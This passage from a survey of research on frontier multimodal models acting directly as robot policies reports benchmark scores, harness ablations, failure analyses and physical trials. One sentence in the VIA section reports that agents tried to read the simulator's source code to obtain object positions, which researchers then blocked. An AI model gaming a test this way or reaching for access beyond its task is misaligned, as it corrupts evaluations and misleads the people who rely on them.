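| Precision | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 5.5 | 20.4 |
| Long-horizon | 8.3 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 14.7 | 32.3 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 1.7 | 47.4 | 4.6 | 47.4 |
| Open | 31.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Average | 22.5 | 0.9 | 19.3 | 6.9 | 19.3 |

Astra had the highest average of all 43 models, ahead of DM0.5, the best specialised model. DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.9%. All three language models used the same software to turn targets into movements, so that software cannot explain why Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5.

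Astra leads the specialised models only because of the Open group, without which DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. The gaps on single tasks are even larger. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place, and no specialised model managed more than 0.7%. It failed every attempt at inserting tubes, while DM0.5 succeeded in 59.3%. In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task, while the specialised model G0.5 completed it in 90% of attempts. When Astra tried to build a tower, it sometimes knocked over the blocks it had already stacked.

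Astra's low scores may partly reflect the set-up. The model could act only by naming a position for the gripper to reach, which suits picking and placing but not movements that need continuous contact. It also saw pictures from only the last two turns, which made the Memory tasks harder.

Astra did not stay at the top. By 1 October, Williams was describing it as only "briefly" the leading model on RoboDojo.

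### Other simulators and other hands

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on 164 tasks from five benchmarks as part of a study with more than 2,000 trials. Their software harness, GPT-GEAR, supplies the model with images and tools. In these runs it also gave Astra demonstrations, so the scores are not zero-shot. Each task had 10 or 20 trials, fewer than the official protocols require.

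| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | A specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (altered scenes, one arm) | 83.5 | 83.9 (π0.5) |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | 76.0 | 66.8 (OpenWAM-α) |
| UniVTAC (insertion, with touch sensors) | 72.5 | 62.9 (FTP-1) |
| RoboDojo | 26.9 | 19.3 (DM0.5) |
| RoboCasa GR1 (humanoid hands) | 19.0 | 60.5 (OpenWAM-α) |

Astra did far worse with the humanoid robot, whose fingers have many more joints to control than a gripper. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, also found that Astra struggled to coordinate a hand's fingers when it controlled the hand directly. In Galbot's navigation tests, by contrast, Astra followed route instructions successfully in 92% of attempts and found an object in 82%, although its searches involved long detours.

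Zhou and colleagues also sorted the 164 tasks by six kinds of demand, and a task could count under several. They conclude that Astra understands tasks much better than it carries them out. That gap is partly due to the mix of benchmarks, because the humanoid benchmark supplied 480 of the 1,050 trials labelled as precision and none of those labelled as task understanding. The last column below shows the success rates without the humanoid benchmark.

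| Demand | All five benchmarks | Without the humanoid benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Task understanding | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Generalisation | 59.2 | 72.3 |
| Memory | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Precision | 36.2 | 50.7 |
| Rotation, pouring and similar movements | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Long-horizon | 33.0 | 38.3 |

The gap shrinks but does not disappear. Precision tasks also vary widely in difficulty. Astra succeeded in 77.5% of the precision trials in RoboTwin 2.0, about the same as its overall rate on that benchmark, but in only 15.7% of those in RoboDojo.

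The same team tried five tasks on a physical robot without demonstrations, and Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 trials. It placed a block in a bowl every time but never picked up a mango lying beside a peach. The mango was longer than the gripper's opening, so Astra had to turn the gripper to grasp the mango's shorter side.

NVIDIA's Astranomy study uses another simulator, RoboLab-120, whose 120 tasks test visual recognition, relations between objects and the order of steps. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra's success rate on RoboLab-120 was 57.1% with the standard budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget. The best VLA in its comparison, π0.5, scored 28.0%.

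### Tasks that require memory

RoboMME is a benchmark of 16 simulated tasks that cannot be solved from the current picture alone, such as finding a cube after containers have covered it and swapped places. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) kept the whole episode in Astra's prompt, including frames from every movement. Astra completed 92.1% of 800 episodes. The best entry on the leaderboard, a model trained on RoboMME's demonstrations, completed 60.8%. Its developers reached 75.5% with nine times as much training data.

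People had scored 90.5% by choosing a skill and an object, while a planner with full knowledge of the scene moved the arm. Using the same interface, Astra scored 77.8% with the benchmark's own prompts and 92.3% after the team gave it denser video frames on some tasks and a corrected prompt on another. The same changes raised GPT-4o's score only from 30.8% to 31.9%, so it could make little use of the extra information.

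Two tasks accounted for 46 of Astra's 63 failures. In one, Astra recognised how it should push a cube but declared the task finished with the gripper still closed, which the simulator counts as incomplete. The other required pressing a button just as a moving cube reached a target, and Astra pressed too late or touched the button by accident. Jedlicki and colleagues warn that they developed their set-up on the test episodes, which can raise a score. They also specified the reference frame in the prompt, telling Astra that "left" and "right" meant the robot's own and that the front camera showed them reversed.

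### Claude and Gemini on the same tasks

In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose models with the same harness on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with four tracks. The table shows their scores, which give partial credit for completed steps, alongside those of the three highest-scoring specialised models in the comparison.

| | Overall | Instruction following | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness |
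|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (specialised) | 77.5 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (specialised) | 76.9 | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.3 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0 | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.9 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
| DM0.5 (specialised) | 70.8 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.9 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |

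Claude Opus 5.5 matched Astra overall, so by October more than one company's models had achieved this level of direct control. Three of the four general-purpose models beat every listed specialised model at spatial reasoning, which covers picking up an object by its position, ordering objects by size and stacking. All four did worse than every specialised model at general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and opening doors. Gemini 4 Argon's scores may understate its ability, because Huang and colleagues ran it at medium reasoning effort and the others at high, as its high-effort responses were too slow for the test.

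The robustness track repeats the instruction-following tasks under changed conditions. When the camera was moved, Astra's score fell from 99 to 85 and Opus 5.5's from 97 to 77. The harness supplied the cameras' calibration, which may have helped. GPT-6.1 Sol coped well with a moved camera, but its score fell from 96 to 18 when images were noisy or partly blocked, or when frames were missing.

All four general-purpose models scored zero at stacking bowls because they used up their steps trying to grip the rim. Yet several models, including Astra, often stacked bowls on physical arms in another study that October. A score on one version of a task is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does the task in general.

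### Progress between July and October

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six RoboDojo tasks, using a physical two-armed robot. Each model had 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. Trials could earn partial credit. For example, getting two of three objects into a safe scored 50%.

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average, 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind, which is too close to rank the two models. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.5% at high reasoning effort and slightly more with a faster service. The two leading scores reflect partial progress, since few trials reached the end of a task. GPT-6 Astra graded all the videos, including those of its own trials.

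To measure progress, Leet and colleagues took each model that set a new record and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its score against its release date. The line implies

score after t days = starting score × 2^(t ÷ 53.9)

so the record doubled about every 54 days. The 95% confidence interval is 36 to 60 days, and it is that wide partly because it is unclear whether Argon's tiny lead counts as a record. The trend covers only four months and cannot last long. One more doubling from 48.4% would bring the score to 97%, and the scale ends at 100%.

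The best speed also rose, from 12.4 to 54.4 completed steps per hour, and the lowest cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38. Argon scored highest but was the slowest, at 7.1 steps per hour, and its long pauses sometimes left an arm holding an awkward position until the arm overheated.

Much of the improvement came from grasping. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of attempts, while Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 32% to 39%. Better models also coped better with hardware faults such as sagging arms. The gripper's sensor gives the same reading when holding a bowl's thin edge as when empty, so the stronger models lifted the bowl slightly to check their grip. The five strongest models completed the bowl task in at least 70% of trials, and the four weakest in at most 25%.

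### Which comparisons are fair

Comparisons are easiest to interpret when different general-purpose models run in the same harness on the same tasks, as when Astra outperformed GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo. Comparisons with specialised models are harder to interpret because the two kinds of model are prepared differently.

The RoboMME leader, like most specialised models, had trained on demonstrations of the benchmark's own tasks. Astra had no such training on RoboDojo or RoboMME, so the comparison favoured its rivals. On RoboDojo, however, Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised models had not received. Du and colleagues tested π0.5 without its usual fine-tuning. Astra's lead in those tests shows that it works better than π0.5 when neither is fine-tuned, but not that it would beat a fine-tuned π0.5.

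Time limits also differ, and they affect scores. On RoboLab-120, Astra gained 12 points from a larger budget. Most simulators pause while the model computes its next action, so a conveyor belt or a swinging cube stops moving too. Success rates in these simulators measure whether a model can find the right movements, but not whether it can find them quickly, as a factory would need. In the RoboMME study, Astra took 18 seconds per decision on average. In the GPT-GEAR runs, a RoboDojo attempt took 28 minutes, more than ten times as long as specialised models of the starVLA family needed.

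Simulated arms also leave out faults such as sag and poor calibration, which caused problems for every model that Leet and colleagues tested. NVIDIA reports that specialised models' rankings on RoboLab correlate strongly with their rankings on RoboArena, a benchmark with physical robots. Nobody has shown such a correlation for general-purpose models. Zhang and colleagues began testing Astra on RoboDojo's physical tasks but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was a full success, and those trials are a selected sample. Leet and colleagues' study included no specialised models, so it cannot show whether specialised or general-purpose models perform better on real arms.

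### What a completed task is evidence of

No learned robot model corrects Astra's aim in these tests, so when it picks up the right object, it must have turned pictures into a position in metres accurate enough for a grasp. Zhou and colleagues checked this directly by making Astra state the distance to objects before it moved. Given ordinary pictures and the cameras' properties, its average error was 1.9, 3.8 and 3.4 cm in three example tasks. Errors of that size are small enough to find a bowl and correct the approach, but too large to plug in a charger without further adjustment. Astra did badly on Ropedia Xperience 2's distance questions, so a model can be poor at answering such questions and still control an arm usefully. When it controls an arm, it can look again after every movement.

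Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra depended on familiar conditions. They changed the camera images or controls in eight arrangements of a picking task that Astra had already solved. It succeeded in all eight with every picture upside down, in six with the pictures mirrored, and in four with the signs of the position coordinates reversed. In one successful trial with reversed coordinates, it wrote that the wrist camera showed it had confused forward and back. A fixed sequence of remembered movements would have failed under reversed coordinates. The test is small, though, and the limits stated in the tool's description could have helped Astra infer the reversal.

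These results do not show whether Astra was trained on similar tasks. OpenAI keeps the training data private, and many robot simulators, demonstrations and research papers are public. Zhang and colleagues describe the overlap with benchmark material as "unquantified rather than ruled out". GPT-5.5's near-zero scores do not rule out such training either, because OpenAI could have added robot data between the two models.

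A new test can reduce the chance of overlap. Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-GeoMotion from LIBERO's familiar objects, with simple instructions but awkward geometry. In one task, the robot must turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening, and in another it must stand a book upright in a slot. Astra completed 4 of 36 scenes without demonstrations. It may have scored low because its skill comes mainly from tasks like ordinary picking and placing, or because it understood the layouts but lacked the fine control to act on them. The team reports scores only for Astra, so it is unclear how hard the scenes are for a specialised model or for a person operating the robot.

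## What the model contributes and what tools, demonstrations and retries contribute

When GPT-6 Astra picks up a cup, it relies partly on its harness, the software around the model, which can do much of the spatial work. If a tool in the harness finds the cup and returns its coordinates, the model only has to name the cup. Researchers separate the two contributions by changing the model and keeping the harness, by changing the harness and keeping the model, or by judging each of the robot's actions individually.

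### Taking away ready-made commands

A model can also control a robot by writing a program for it. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier in this way on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Each task was run 100 times at every level of help.

At the easiest level, the model could call ready-made commands that combined perception, geometry and movement, and the simulator supplied the exact positions of objects. The second level kept the commands but located the objects from camera images. The third replaced the commands with basic functions, such as one that outlines a named object in a picture and one that calculates the joint angles for a gripper position, and included examples of how to use them. The fourth removed the examples.

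Average success fell at each harder level. Programs that crashed explain only part of the fall, so much of the success at the easier levels came from the people who wrote the commands. At the hardest level, programs that seven of the researchers wrote using the same functions as the models succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average, and no model matched them. That comparison favours the people, because they ran and debugged their programs, while each model had one attempt and no feedback.

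Feedback made up for much of the missing help. Models usually succeeded more often when they could run several programs in a row and read the output and error messages. Adding a camera picture after each program lowered success compared with text alone, but adding a separate vision model's written description of what had changed in the picture raised it. With these descriptions, models that had only the basic functions could do as well as models with ready-made commands. These results are for 2025 models. GPT-6 Astra controls robots directly from the pictures.

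### One interface and six models

*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) kept the interface fixed and changed the model. The interface draws a virtual gripper over a 3D view of the scene. The model moves the virtual gripper, receives an updated picture and can correct the position any number of times before sending the actual gripper there. The interface doesn't locate objects by name or choose grasps. The table shows success rates on a simulated arm, with ten runs per task.

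| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 40 | 70 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| Arrange seven blocks as a rainbow | 70 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Fit a square nut onto a peg | 30 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Build a T from three blocks | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Average of all six tasks | 43 | 65 | 85 | 38 | 73 | 100 |

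Models from the same company also used the same agent software, so the differences between them come from the models. In a control without the virtual gripper, the models saw the same pictures and sent their targets straight to the same controller. Astra still succeeded in 93% of runs, about four fewer successes out of 60 than with the gripper, while all the other models did far worse than they had with it. The weaker models needed a way to check a position before committing to it, while Astra could mostly do without one.

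The T-shaped structure tests planning and placement separately. It consists of two blocks side by side on top of a third block of the same size, which is too narrow to support both unless it is turned by 45 degrees. All the models worked out that the bottom block had to be turned, but most then failed to put the upper blocks in the right place, because the task tolerates an error of only about 8 mm.

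Hu and colleagues also wrote example lists of gripper positions for five of the tasks. These raised the success rate of Opus 4.8 from 62% to 76% and that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 68% to 74%. Sol's gain was three runs out of 50, and it did worse on two of the tasks when given the lists. Nobody tested the lists with Astra, which had little room to improve.

The researchers had to block internet search and file access because agents sometimes tried to read the simulator's source code to find the objects' exact positions, which would have let them succeed without perception.

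### Rebuilding the harness around GPT-6 Astra

The reverse experiment keeps Astra and changes the harness. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) started from the official RoboDojo harness, with which Astra had first led that benchmark, and tested changes one after another. Each version ran on the same 111 attempts, covering all 42 simulated tasks. The table shows the changes that were kept, each added to those above it. The score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

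| Harness | Score | Full successes, % | Minimum cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official version | 29.7 | 22.5 | not given |
| Keeps every picture from the attempt | 34.7 | 27.1 | $3.76 |
| Stops each movement after 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 31.0 | $4.94 |
| Reports finger positions and forces | 39.8 | 33.3 | $5.51 |
| Adds estimated depth images | 42.4 | 35.4 | $7.74 |
| Lets the model run code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3 | $12.53 |

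Better software therefore almost doubled the success rate without changing the model or adding a learned robot model. The official harness had shown Astra only the latest pictures and carried out each movement to the end, even when the movement-planning software sent the arm in a clearly wrong direction. Stopping early gives the model a chance to look again. With the first two changes, Astra's score on the tasks that require precision rose from 12.7 to 25.0, close to the score of DM0.5, the best specialised model in the first comparison. Some of the weakness that the first tests found in Astra therefore came from the harness. However, each version ran only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

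Depth images had the clearest effect on the arm's behaviour. In the 42 attempts that the team reviewed on video, the gripper closed on nothing 41 times before this change and 16 times after it. The depth images came from Depth Pro, a model that estimates depth from a single ordinary picture. Its distances were wrong by tens of centimetres, but it was nearly always right about which surfaces were closer than others. Exact depth from the simulator gave a higher overall score (46.0 against 42.4) but about the same number of empty grasps (17). Astra had evidently been missing mainly the front-to-back order of surfaces when it grasped.

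The last step combined two changes, so its eight-point gain cannot be attributed to code alone. Astra used code for geometry in 123 of 132 cases. Typically, it identified the pixels showing a tube's tip and a rack's holes in images from two cameras, and a few lines of code converted those pixels into positions in metres by calculating where the lines of sight met. On one arrangement of the tube task, the score rose from 40 to 100 with fewer decisions, so that gain came from better targets rather than a longer attempt.

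Giving Astra named skills such as "pick" and "hand over" lowered its score from 38.0 to 34.6, and commands relative to the gripper's current position lowered it to 33.9. Adding a specialised model that suggested grasps did not improve on the depth images alone. Astra did best with plain commands and more information about the scene, unlike the 2025 models that Fu and colleagues tested.

### Demonstrations and extra steps

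In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, researchers gave Astra the demonstrations that specialised robot models train on, without changing its weights. Before the test, Astra studied the demonstrations for each task and compiled a package of notes, reference pictures, example movements, short programs and advice on recovering from errors. The researchers then froze the package, and Astra consulted it in every test attempt.

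On four tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, Astra succeeded in 70.8% of attempts without the package and 90.8% with it. On RoboDojo, the team also combined Astra with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on that benchmark.

| Set-up on RoboDojo | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9 |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8 |
| Astra alone | 15.6 |
| π0.5 proposes movements, Astra approves or corrects them | 25.8 |
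| Astra with its package | 29.7 |
| Astra with its package, correcting π0.5 | 54.2 |

Astra did not improve π0.5's performance by setting subgoals, but it helped a great deal by correcting π0.5's movements before the arm carried them out. Astra therefore did more than plan, since it also judged whether a proposed position was right. But Astra alone succeeded in only 15.6% of attempts, so most of the full combination's 54.2% success rate depended on the demonstrations and π0.5. The full combination also used about 7.5 times as many tokens as Astra alone.

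Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit from demonstrations on the same benchmark. Astra scored 39.9 with pictures from a successful attempt, 35.2 with a written record of it, and 38.0 with neither. They gave Astra only one example per task, while the other team let it study the whole training set and write its own programs, which may explain why the results differ. In their mahjong task, one example was not enough. One arm cannot both flip a tile and place it, and Astra tried passing the tile to the other arm only after seeing a demonstration. It then copied the handover but knocked over the row of tiles on the last push and scored zero.

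What Astra learns from demonstrations also seems specific to the tasks they cover. RoboDojo's Open group has no demonstrations of its own, so Astra used a package based on the other four groups. With that package, Astra did worse on the Open group than on any other, although the Open group had been one of its strongest without demonstrations.

The score also depends on the step limit, which the team raised to as much as ten times the benchmarks' normal limit. On RoboDojo, this roughly tripled Astra's success rate with the package, to 81.9%, with the largest gains on tasks that require precision. About three quarters of the attempts that were unfinished at the official limit succeeded with more steps. This suggests that much of the apparent inability was slowness, at least in a simulator, where a missed grasp has no consequences and the scene doesn't change while the model is deciding what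 to do. Attempts took more than three hours on average. The 81.9% is not comparable with other models' scores, which were measured under the official limit.

Extra steps helped only when a mistake was reversible and Astra could identify what was wrong. In one attempt, it knocked over a cup and could not put the spilled liquid back. In another, it had to hang a mug on a peg. It treated the mug as hanging because the handle overlapped the peg in the head camera's picture, but a single picture cannot show whether the peg passes through the handle or behind it.

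### Judging every action

Whole-task scores do not show what goes wrong within an attempt. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du and colleagues had Astra state its immediate aim with every command, such as lowering the gripper around the purple block. A second copy of Astra, the critic, then received the task, the stated aim and pictures from before and after the action. It judged whether the action had achieved the aim and, if not, chose a cause. When the action was closing the gripper, the critic also saw whether the object rose in the next movement. Without the stated aim, the critic could not judge most actions, because the same movement can be a failed grasp or a successful approach. Astra succeeded in 42 of 76 matched tasks whether or not it had to state its aims.

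The data cover about 130,000 actions from 12 benchmarks, though four in five come from RoboDojo. Of Astra's successful attempts, 49.8% contained at least one failed action. Attempts without a failed action succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those with one or two and 13.3% for those with more. Part of this decline is probably because harder tasks cause more failed actions and are also less likely to be completed.

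The next table is based on the 12,163 failed actions in attempts that the benchmarks had scored. Du and colleagues counted a failure as recovered if a later action visibly made up for it.

| What went wrong | Share of failures, % | Recovered by the end, % |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper missed, dropped or no longer held the object | 53.6 | 63.7 |
| The arm bumped into something or moved it by accident | 22.3 | 59.1 |
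| A held object or tool missed its target position | 15.7 | 35.7 |
| The movement stopped too early | 5.8 | 68.2 |
| A tool touched its target without the intended effect | 2.4 | 29.6 |
| The action involved the wrong object, order or category | 0.2 | 85.7 |

Astra recovered from 57.7% of its failures overall, which is further evidence that it does not replay memorised movements. But when a held object missed its target, it recovered only about a third of the time, and nearly all of those recoveries came within 30 actions. Such misses made up 75% and 86% of the failures on two benchmarks that involve fitting parts together, both run without their touch sensors.

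The critic counted a wrong choice only when an action didn't match Astra's own stated aim. If the task required key 3 but Astra decided to press key 7 and did so, that did not count. The 0.2% rate of wrong choices therefore shows that Astra's commands almost always reach for the object it intends, but not that it always intends the right one. Its near-perfect results on RoboColiseum's instruction-following tasks are evidence that it does pick the right object when instructions are simple.

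Astra's plans are less reliable than its choice of objects. Wang and colleagues reviewed the 21 tasks on which their best version scored below 50. In eight, Astra chose a plan that did not suit the arm, such as pouring forwards when the arm could only pour well sideways. Six involved collisions, usually because Astra misjudged the size of the arm or of what it was holding, and six involved objects slipping from the gripper. Some of the low scores had more than one cause.

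### How far to trust a model that grades itself

Astra both performed the actions and judged them, so Du and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human annotators, who labelled 264 of 400 actions as failures. Astra agreed with the annotators on the outcome of 79.25% of the actions and on the cause of 80.68% of the failures. Labelling every action a failure would have matched the annotators on 66% of outcomes, so 79.25% is good but not outstanding.

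The annotators then reviewed the cases where Astra had disagreed with them and accepted its answer in most, which raised agreement to over 90%. That figure is less convincing than the first, because the annotators already knew Astra's answer when they reconsidered. However, many of the disputed actions did have two valid causes, as when a shallow grip also tipped the object over.

Astra showed no sign of grading its own attempts leniently. It marked 19 of the 264 failures as successes, compared with 75 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 81 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The critic's errors matter little for large differences, such as the one between missed grasps and wrong choices, but they matter more for smaller ones, such as the one between collisions and misplaced objects.

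### Why grasps fail, and what one pixel costs

Three in five grasp failures happened as the gripper closed, before it held anything. Most often it pinched only a rim, tip or edge, or closed beside or above the object. About one in five failures happened after the gripper had picked up the object, mostly while carrying it. In another 9.5% of cases, Astra went on lifting or carrying an object that was no longer there. Du and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is fine 3D localisation, meaning locating the gripper precisely relative to the object.

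When distance is calculated from the shift between two cameras' pictures, a small error by the model can be enough to miss an object, and depth is much harder to get right than sideways position. Suppose the focal length is 600 pixels, the cameras are 6 cm apart and the object is 0.5 m away. The shift is then 600 × 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 72 pixels. If the model takes it to be 71, the calculated distance is 600 × 0.06 ÷ 71 = 0.507 m, which is 7 mm too far. A one-pixel error in the object's sideways position moves the estimate by only 0.5 ÷ 600 m, or 0.8 mm.

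A 7 mm error hardly matters for a large block, but it is nearly all of the 8 mm tolerance in the T-shaped structure. A coin lying flat is about 2 mm thick, so a gripper that stops 7 mm too high closes above it. With these cameras, the 1.9 to 3.8 cm errors that Zhou and colleagues found in Astra's distance estimates would correspond to misjudging the shift by three to five pixels.

For small errors, the same geometry gives

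depth error ≈ distance² × pixel error ÷ (f × gap between the cameras)

so the error grows with the square of the distance. At 1 m, the same pixel costs 28 mm, and at 0.25 m it costs less than 2 mm. Moving the cameras four times as far apart has the same benefit as halving the distance. This is why a second look from a wrist camera is worth so much, and why stopping the arm early helped on precise tasks. Code helps in a different way, since it removes the errors of mental arithmetic but not a wrong choice of pixel.

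Better localisation would not prevent every failure, because some come from slippery objects or from forces that no camera shows. But the failures in all three studies suggest that imprecise localisation is a common problem. Depth images cut empty grasps by more than half, and models that had worked out how to build the T-shape still could not place its blocks. GPT-6 Astra is good at recognising which object a task concerns and what should happen to it, and it usually gets the gripper close. It is much less accurate over the last centimetre, as its poor results on questions about distance suggest, and there it depends on depth images, code, a closer look or another try.

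## Trials with physical robots and household scenarios

A physical robot can break a cup by dropping it, and each decision it makes takes time and money. In a home, it also has to judge what it should do, such as whether to give a knife to someone who asks for one. Trials on real hardware are usually small because someone has to reset the table after each attempt, so it matters how much a few attempts can show.

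### A block in a bowl and a puzzle piece in its slot

Robocurve, a two-person company founded in 2026, tests AI models on real robots. Within days of GPT-6 Astra's release, it connected the model to a pair of robot arms, with one camera above the table and one on each wrist. The easier test was to put a red block in a bowl, and the harder one was to hold a round puzzle piece by its knob and fit it into the matching slot.

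Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the block and 2 of 20 with the puzzle piece, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The table adds the costs that *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports from the same tests.

| | Successes out of 20 | 95% interval | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 76 to 99% | $0.94 |
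| Block, Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 22 to 61% | $2.12 |
| Puzzle piece, GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 3 to 30% | $1.36 |
| Puzzle piece, Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 3 to 30% | $2.18 |

The interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. It contains every rate p for which

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ number of trials)

For Astra and the block, the observed rate is 0.95. If p is 0.764, the right-hand side is 1.96 × √(0.764 × 0.236 ÷ 20), or 0.186, which equals the gap between 0.95 and 0.764. The interval starts at about 76% because 19 successes would be too unlikely at any lower rate.

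Twenty trials are enough to show that Astra is much better with the block than with the puzzle piece, because the two intervals are far apart. They are too few to show that Astra is reliable, because 19 successes out of 20 are consistent with a success rate of 80%, which means one failure in five attempts, and with a rate of 98%, which means one in fifty. To be confident that a robot succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester would need to see 59 successes in a row.

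Failed attempts also add to the cost of each success. Astra put the puzzle piece in its slot in 2 of 20 attempts at $1.36 each, or $13.60 per success, compared with about $1 per success at putting the block in the bowl. Attempts with the block averaged 2.5 minutes for Astra and 6.8 minutes for Fable 5.1.

Blanco notes two weaknesses in the comparison. Robocurve tested Astra two days after the other model instead of alternating them, so a knocked camera or a change in lighting could have favoured one of them. The person grading the attempts also knew which model was in control. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 19 to 8 on a task where the grader only has to check whether the block is in the bowl.

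Astra often found the puzzle piece, gripped its knob and moved it close to the slot, but then failed to insert it. This matches its results in simulators, where it also does worst when parts have to fit together.

### Selected videos and counted failures

Robocurve's founders started the company partly because of demonstration videos. In *Robocurve*, a profile from their investor Y Combinator, they write that robots do karate kicks and bake bread on video, but nobody knows how capable the robots are. They have a commercial interest in saying so, since they want to become the standard source of robot capability measurements. But arithmetic supports their concern, because a robot with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Anyone who filmed Astra's 20 attempts at the puzzle piece could have posted two successful clips.

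The company's announcement says that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, could complete simple tasks with these arms and sometimes did better than MolmoAct2, a specialised robot model. Blanco reports that Fable 5 put the block in the bowl once in 20 attempts. Both statements can be true, so a general description like the company's reveals little about how well a model performs a particular task.

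Videos of GPT-6 Astra spread quickly after its release. Williams lists clips of it slicing cucumbers, solving a Rubik's Cube in simulation and driving a car in a parking lot. In an experiment described by 机器之心, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the recording. Astra then did the task with a robot arm on its first try. In another experiment, Astra controlled a simulated five-fingered hand to draw Picasso's dove with a pencil.

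Such videos are still some evidence. Drawing a recognisable dove takes many correct movements in a row, so luck can't explain it as it might explain a block falling into a bowl. The clips also cover a wider range of tasks than any benchmark. They show that Astra can sometimes turn a picture or a recording into suitable movements on a task it has probably not practised. However, they give no success rate, and people rarely post failed attempts.

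One of the more useful demonstrations showed that Astra was too slow to control a simulated four-legged robot in real time. Astra set the robot's joint positions directly, 50 times for each second of walking, and the simulator had to pause during every call to the model. It took 250 calls to produce about five seconds of walking. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow and too unresponsive to sudden changes to take over robotics. Shen added that it is too large to run on board a robot, which would still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

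### Hundreds of trials on real arms

Larger physical trials give narrower confidence intervals. The robotics company XDOF runs Ember-0, a benchmark of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 trials per task. Six identical workstations run in parallel, which reduces the influence of any one machine's faults, and people label each grasping error and collision. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from 量子位, another Chinese technology outlet, reports success rates of 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With 480 trials each, the 95% intervals are about 16 to 23% and 37 to 46%, so the improvement on these tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

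GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before on this benchmark. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid trials. With even a 2% chance of success per trial, they would have had only about a 1 in 18 chance of failing every time, so better luck alone is unlikely to explain the new model's success. Cloth has no fixed shape, so the model had to keep locating the edges as they moved.

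EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a preprint by the ACE-CaP Team, which used Claude Opus 5.5 to develop programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot with three cameras. The programs then ran 30 times per task with no model involved and succeeded in 92.1% of trials (a 95% interval of 88 to 95%). Running a finished program avoids the pause and the charge for each model decision. But the result measures programs that the team developed for known tasks, whereas Astra had to choose each movement during the Robocurve trials.

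*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a study for the data company Toloka, compared ways to control another two-armed robot. On a test that required choosing the right object, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts when it controlled the movements from the camera pictures, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra could only select from a menu of ready-made motions described in words, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on an easier test. Such a menu prevents Astra from adjusting its movements to what the camera shows, so most of its advantage probably came from using the pictures. Direct control cost about $5 per episode.

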